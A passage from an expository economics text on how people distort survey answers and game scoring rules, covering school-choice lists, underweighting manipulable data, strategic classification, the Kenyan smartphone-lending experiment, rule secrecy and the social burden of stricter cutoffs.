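Governments and firms often ask people about things that nobody can buy yet, such as a new park or an unreleased product, so they can't give each person the option they chose. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, ask how a rational person would answer. If she is sure the survey will change nothing, every answer is equally good for her, and economic theory cannot predict what she will say. If she thinks it may influence a decision she cares about, she should give the answer that gets her the best result. Economists call such a survey consequential. In a later commentary, Carson and Groves describe their main purpose as extending revealed preference to some kinds of survey answer.

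The type of question affects whether people answer a consequential survey honestly. Suppose a town asks whether residents want a park that would add $30 to everyone's taxes, and more yes answers make the park more likely. There are only two possible outcomes, so a resident who would pay $50 should say yes and one who would pay $20 should say no. In theory this is true if residents have any influence at all, but Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau's field experiment suggests that a weak chance of affecting policy may not be enough.

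If the town instead asks residents how much they would pay for the park, but taxes everyone the same amount, those who want the park have the same reason to exaggerate as the neighbour who most wanted the street lamp. Adding a third option, such as a smaller park, can give residents a reason to vote tactically, as in the town's choice between a park, a pool and a library.

People may overstate or understate what they would pay for a product, depending on how they expect their answers to be used. Suppose a bakery asks people whether they would buy a new loaf for $6. A customer who would pay only $4 may say yes to get the loaf onto the shelves, since she can decide later whether to buy it. Another customer who would pay $7 may say no if she is sure the bakery will sell the loaf anyway and thinks it will use the survey to set the price.

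When the products already exist, a firm can reward people with one of the options they say they like, but this limits what it can ask. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) considers surveys that ask for an unranked shortlist of acceptable products. Under some natural requirements, a reward can make honesty optimal only if the firm asks for either the person's favourite acceptable product or every product she finds acceptable. A firm that wants an unranked top three from someone who would accept ten products can't reward her in a way that guarantees an honest answer.

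## Inference that expects manipulation

An observer that can't reward honesty has to learn what it can from distorted choices. The coffee shop did this by adding back its customer's missing 2 ounces, which it could do only because it knew how much she stood to lose from its estimate. Economists have tried similar corrections on real data, including school applications.

### Working back from a school application

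In some cities, families list schools in order, and each school offers its places first to the children who listed it first. Suppose a family likes school A best, then school B, and sees no value in school C. If it lists A first, its daughter has a 40 per cent chance of a place there, but if she misses out, B will already be full and she will go to C. If it lists B first, she has a 90 per cent chance of getting into B and otherwise goes to C. The family does better to list B first unless it values A more than 2.25 times as much as B.

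An official who assumes the list is truthful will conclude that the family prefers B, but an economist who knows the odds will draw the less precise but true conclusion that A is worth less than 2.25 times as much as B. Lists from many families living at different distances from each school can narrow that range.

Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini used this approach in 2018 to study school choice in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They estimated that 83 per cent of pupils got the school they had listed first, but only 72 per cent got the school they wanted most. An official looking only at the lists would have overestimated how well the system was working.

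The correction depends on what families believed about their chances of admission. If the family in the example thought its daughter had only a 20 per cent chance at A, it would list B first unless A was worth more than 4.5 times as much, so the economist's limit of 2.25 would be wrong. And if a family simply lists schools in the order it likes them, the correction distorts an honest answer. These assumptions affected the main policy conclusion in Cambridge. The average pupil was slightly better off under the city's system than under one that rewards honest lists if families had judged their chances well and chosen strategically, but worse off if they had listed their true preferences.

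Gabrielle Fack, Julien Grenet and Yinghua He proposed a more cautious method in 2019, for places where schools admit pupils by a known score. If school A required 80 points, B required 65 and C required 50, and a pupil with 70 points went to B, an observer using this method infers that she prefers B to C. The observer infers nothing about A, which she may have left off her list because she had no chance. The method assumes that she ended up at her favourite among the schools that would have taken her, but not that her list was honest. In data from Paris, Fack, Grenet and He found evidence against the assumption that lists are honest, but not against this weaker one. The observer therefore can't learn how much pupils want the schools they couldn't get into.

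### Promising to use the data less

An observer can also reduce the distortion itself. Take the university that judges applicants by a test that some can game better than others, with stakes of 2. If it adds $k$ points to its estimate of a student's natural score for each extra point on the test, its average squared error is

$$(1-k)^2 + 4k^4.$$

The first term is the error from giving students too little credit for real differences between them. The second is the error from gaming. A larger weight encourages more gaming, and the gaming then causes more error because the university relies more on the manipulated data.

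| Weight, $k$ | Too little credit | Gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A university that trusts the test completely does worse than one that ignores it. The weight of 0.5 is the equilibrium because it makes the best use of the scores that students produce when they expect that weight. But the university does better if it promises to use 0.42 and students believe it. Frankel and Kartik explain that moving slightly below the equilibrium weight causes only a second-order loss, because that weight was already the best for the existing scores, while the reduction in gaming is a first-order gain. In this example, students also spend about 30 per cent less on gaming, though Frankel and Kartik judge the university's result only by accuracy.

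The university has an incentive to break its promise. Once students have taken the test expecting a weight of 0.42, their scores contain less gaming than usual, and the best weight for those scores is about 0.59. Switching to that weight would cut the university's error from 0.46 to 0.41. But students who foresee the switch will game more, and both sides will end up back at a weight of 0.5.

Competition makes it harder to keep a promise to underuse data. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit records is at a disadvantage to banks that don't, and the same is true of a college that underuses admissions tests. Their result then becomes a case for government intervention, or a description of what colluding firms might agree to do.

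Underuse wouldn't help if every student gamed equally, because the university could then simply subtract the extra points.

### Letting someone else keep the score

A university that can't trust itself to keep the promise could hire an agency to combine its data into a single score. The agency can't just shrink the test results, because the university would scale them back up. It needs at least two measures so that it can change the balance between them. The economist Ian Ball has studied how the agency should choose the weights when it shares the university's goal of accurate decisions but can't control how the university uses the score.

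Suppose the university also interviews applicants. They can't game the interview, but its result contains random error with a variance of 1, the same as the variance of natural scores. The stakes are still 2.

| Who chooses the weights | Weight on test | Weight on interview | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, seeing both results | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.291 |
| Agency, passing on only the total | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.276 |
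| University, bound by a promise | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.271 |

The agency gives the test less weight than the university would, so students game it less. Once the results are in, the university would like to give the test more weight, but it can't because it sees only the total. In this example the agency achieves about three quarters of the improvement that a binding promise would, though even the full improvement is modest. The agency also stops being useful if the university sees the separate results.

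The consumer score that gives extra weight to old purchases similarly keeps firms from reacting too strongly to the latest ones. An agency can also randomise. Richter and Roketskiy write in *Manipulative consumers* that Ball shows this discourages manipulation because people find it harder to tell which data to change.

### Measuring what manipulation costs

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, a name taken from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In their model, an observer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then change what the rule measures if acceptance is worth the cost. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but they found a fast method for some kinds of cost (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). In 2020, Juan Perdomo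 and colleagues introduced a broader idea, performative prediction, which covers any prediction that changes what it predicts. They asked when an observer that keeps retraining its model on new data will settle on a stable rule.

Most companies respond to manipulation by retraining their models, which can fail badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where people could easily game the best predictor. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the rule still swung between relying heavily and lightly on that predictor, and its squared errors were in the thousands whenever people responded to the rule. A rule that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of about 7.

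To design such a rule, the observer has to know how easily people can change each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated the apps that many Kenyans use to borrow money, which decide whom to lend to from similar data. The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, participants got the same payment however they used their phones.
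2. In simple weeks, the app paid them for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
3. In complex weeks, it paid them up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had some characteristic, such as a high income.

The control weeks showed naive behaviour, and the simple weeks showed how much people would change it for a given reward. As with the coffee buyer, the model assumes that the cost of a change rises with the square of its size. If changing a behaviour by $d$ units costs $c\,d^2/2$ cents, a person offered 1 cent per unit will change it by $1/c$ units.

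| Behaviour | Estimated cost, $c$ | Weekly change for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |

A standard statistical method, using only data from the control weeks, estimated income from calls made, texts sent and texts received. The method that allowed for manipulation kept most of the weight on calls, gave texts sent about a quarter of their previous weight, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change.

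In the complex weeks, the app told some participants only which characteristic it was estimating. It told others the exact rule and gave them a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical difference, across all the characteristics tested, between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on participants' true characteristics.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
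|---|---|---|
| Standard method | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Method allowing for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When participants knew the rule, allowing for manipulation reduced the error by 11 per cent. For income alone the reduction was 5 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. When the rule was secret, the reduction was also too small to be sure of.

This is the best test so far of a correction designed in advance, because real people tried to beat the rules and the researchers knew the right answers. But the phone data explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. The model also overestimated the damage from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rules once participants knew them, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for its own rules, $4.02, was much closer to the actual error.

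Paying people to change their behaviour for weeks is expensive, but there may be cheaper ways to measure how costly each behaviour is to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated their estimates in an online appendix using only one paid week per person and got almost the same ranking of behaviours. They also asked 171 people, including researchers and American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but rules based on them still did much better than the standard rule in simulations for one characteristic and about as well for the other.

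This method is harder to apply to tastes than to incomes. The researchers could train their model on the incomes participants reported when their answers affected nothing, but a shop rarely has such a record of what its customers would pay.

### Keeping the rule secret

The Kenyan results seem to support keeping the rules secret. Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 per cent. Disclosed rules that accounted for manipulation still had an error 9 per cent higher than the secret standard rules. Participants who didn't know the rule could do little to beat it, and more often than not they changed the behaviours it used in the wrong direction.

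But they had only a week to work out each rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who spent several months testing a lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out how its algorithm approved loans, and took $30,000 in a day. A lender that relies on secrecy may get no warning before a loss like this. Rules can also leak to people with a reason to help applicants. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of the Kenya paper, cites research on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

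Applicants can now also ask a chatbot for advice. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) had language models advise people how to divide their effort among the things that a scoring rule measured. The models didn't know the exact rule, but in most settings their advice raised scores by as much as the theoretically best response did. However, they sometimes recommended more effort than the reward was worth. Hiding a rule helps an observer less if people can often guess it from general knowledge.

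Secrecy also conflicts with people's right to know how others judge them. European Union law entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. A rejected loan applicant who doesn't know what counted against her can't improve it, or correct it if it was a mistake.

Keeping a rule secret can leave different groups with different ideas of what it rewards. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models groups that each adjust to their own estimate of a hidden rule. In one example, the rule uses three features. One group can learn only about the first and third, and another only about the second and third. An observer that wants both groups to improve should put extra emphasis on the third feature, because it is the only one that both know about.

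### When a seller knows too much

Richter and Roketskiy show why collecting more data about customers may not let a seller charge keen ones more. Suppose it would take a customer $12 worth of effort to disguise everything about her that a seller can see. If the seller sees only one thing, such as the neighbourhood she gives as her address, it can charge keen customers from one neighbourhood up to $12 more than those from another. If the gap were larger, the customers facing the higher price would give a different address.

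Suppose the seller sees 12 unrelated things about each customer, each of which costs $1 to disguise. None can change her price by more than $1, and many of the small differences cancel out. In Richter and Roketskiy's model, the most the seller can gain from the data falls to a twelfth of what it was, and it approaches zero as the number of things grows. Customers don't necessarily benefit, because their effort to disguise themselves is wasted. Keen customers can still lose as much as $6 each on average, however many things the seller sees.

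The seller can recover its gain by secretly picking one of the 12 at random and ignoring the rest. Disguising one thing still costs her $1, but it now helps only one time in 12, so it is worthwhile only if it would change the price by more than $12. The data are then worth as much to the seller as when it could see only one thing.

For this secrecy to work, the seller must also promise not to use the 11 things it ignored. Customers have mostly left their data undisguised, so those 11 things contain a lot of information about who is keen. The seller will want to use them, and customers who expect this will go back to disguising their data. Richter and Roketskiy suggest that the seller could make its promise credible by leaving the data with an independent intermediary.

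### Who pays for the correction

An observer can judge people more accurately by setting a stricter cutoff, but this can burden people who already deserved to pass. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a natural credit score of at least 50. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and each point she adds to her score by gaming costs her $10, so she will add up to 10 points. If the bank accepts scores of 50 and above, it will lend to people whose natural scores are as low as 40. If it raises the cutoff to 60, it will lend to exactly the people it wants, but an applicant with a natural score of 52 will now have to spend $80 on gaming to get a loan she already deserved.

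Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) called this harm to deserving applicants the social burden. They proved that when an institution raises its bar to counter gaming, any gain to the institution comes with a larger burden on these applicants. The coffee buyer was in the same position as the applicants. Once the shop corrected for her distortion, she had to keep distorting her behaviour to avoid looking keener than she was.

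The burden falls unequally when some people find gaming harder. Suppose a second group of applicants has to spend $20 a point, perhaps because they can't afford good advice, so they will add at most 5 points. With the bar at 60, the bank turns away those whose natural scores are between 50 and 55, although they deserve loans. If it lowers the bar to 55 to accept them, it also accepts people in the first group with natural scores from 45 to 50. With a bar between 55 and 60, it makes both mistakes. Two bars would solve the problem, but the bank may not know who belongs to which group, and the law may forbid treating the groups differently.

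Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2019) found this pattern in a more general model. The observer wrongly accepts some members of the group that can game cheaply and wrongly rejects some members of the other. They also found that subsidising the second group's gaming can backfire. Suppose the bank sets its bar at 57 and then pays half of that group's gaming costs. Everyone can now add 10 points, so the bank raises the bar to 60. A member of the second group with a natural score of 58, who used to get a loan without gaming, now has to spend $20. Some members with lower scores gain, but Hu and colleagues show that in some cases both groups end up worse off overall and only the observer benefits.

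The Kenyan experiment suggests that the ability to game a model can vary widely even among people recruited in one city. Participants in the top tenth for this ability found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9 per cent, so asking participants about their skills couldn't have identified most of the people best able to game the model.

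Some applicants could also raise their scores by becoming better borrowers. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can game a rule, improve, or do nothing, where the difficulty of gaming and improving differs between groups. Some of them are close enough to the acceptance threshold that improving would certainly get them accepted, but they game the rule and risk rejection because gaming is easier. Raising the threshold can be a poor remedy if it puts improvement out of reach for the people who already find it hardest.

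An observer can include these costs when it designs its rule. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), another version of the Kenya paper, recalculates the rules for a policymaker who cares about the effort participants put into gaming as well as accuracy. The rules typically shifted further towards behaviours that are hard to change. This saves people effort but judges them more by things they can do little about.
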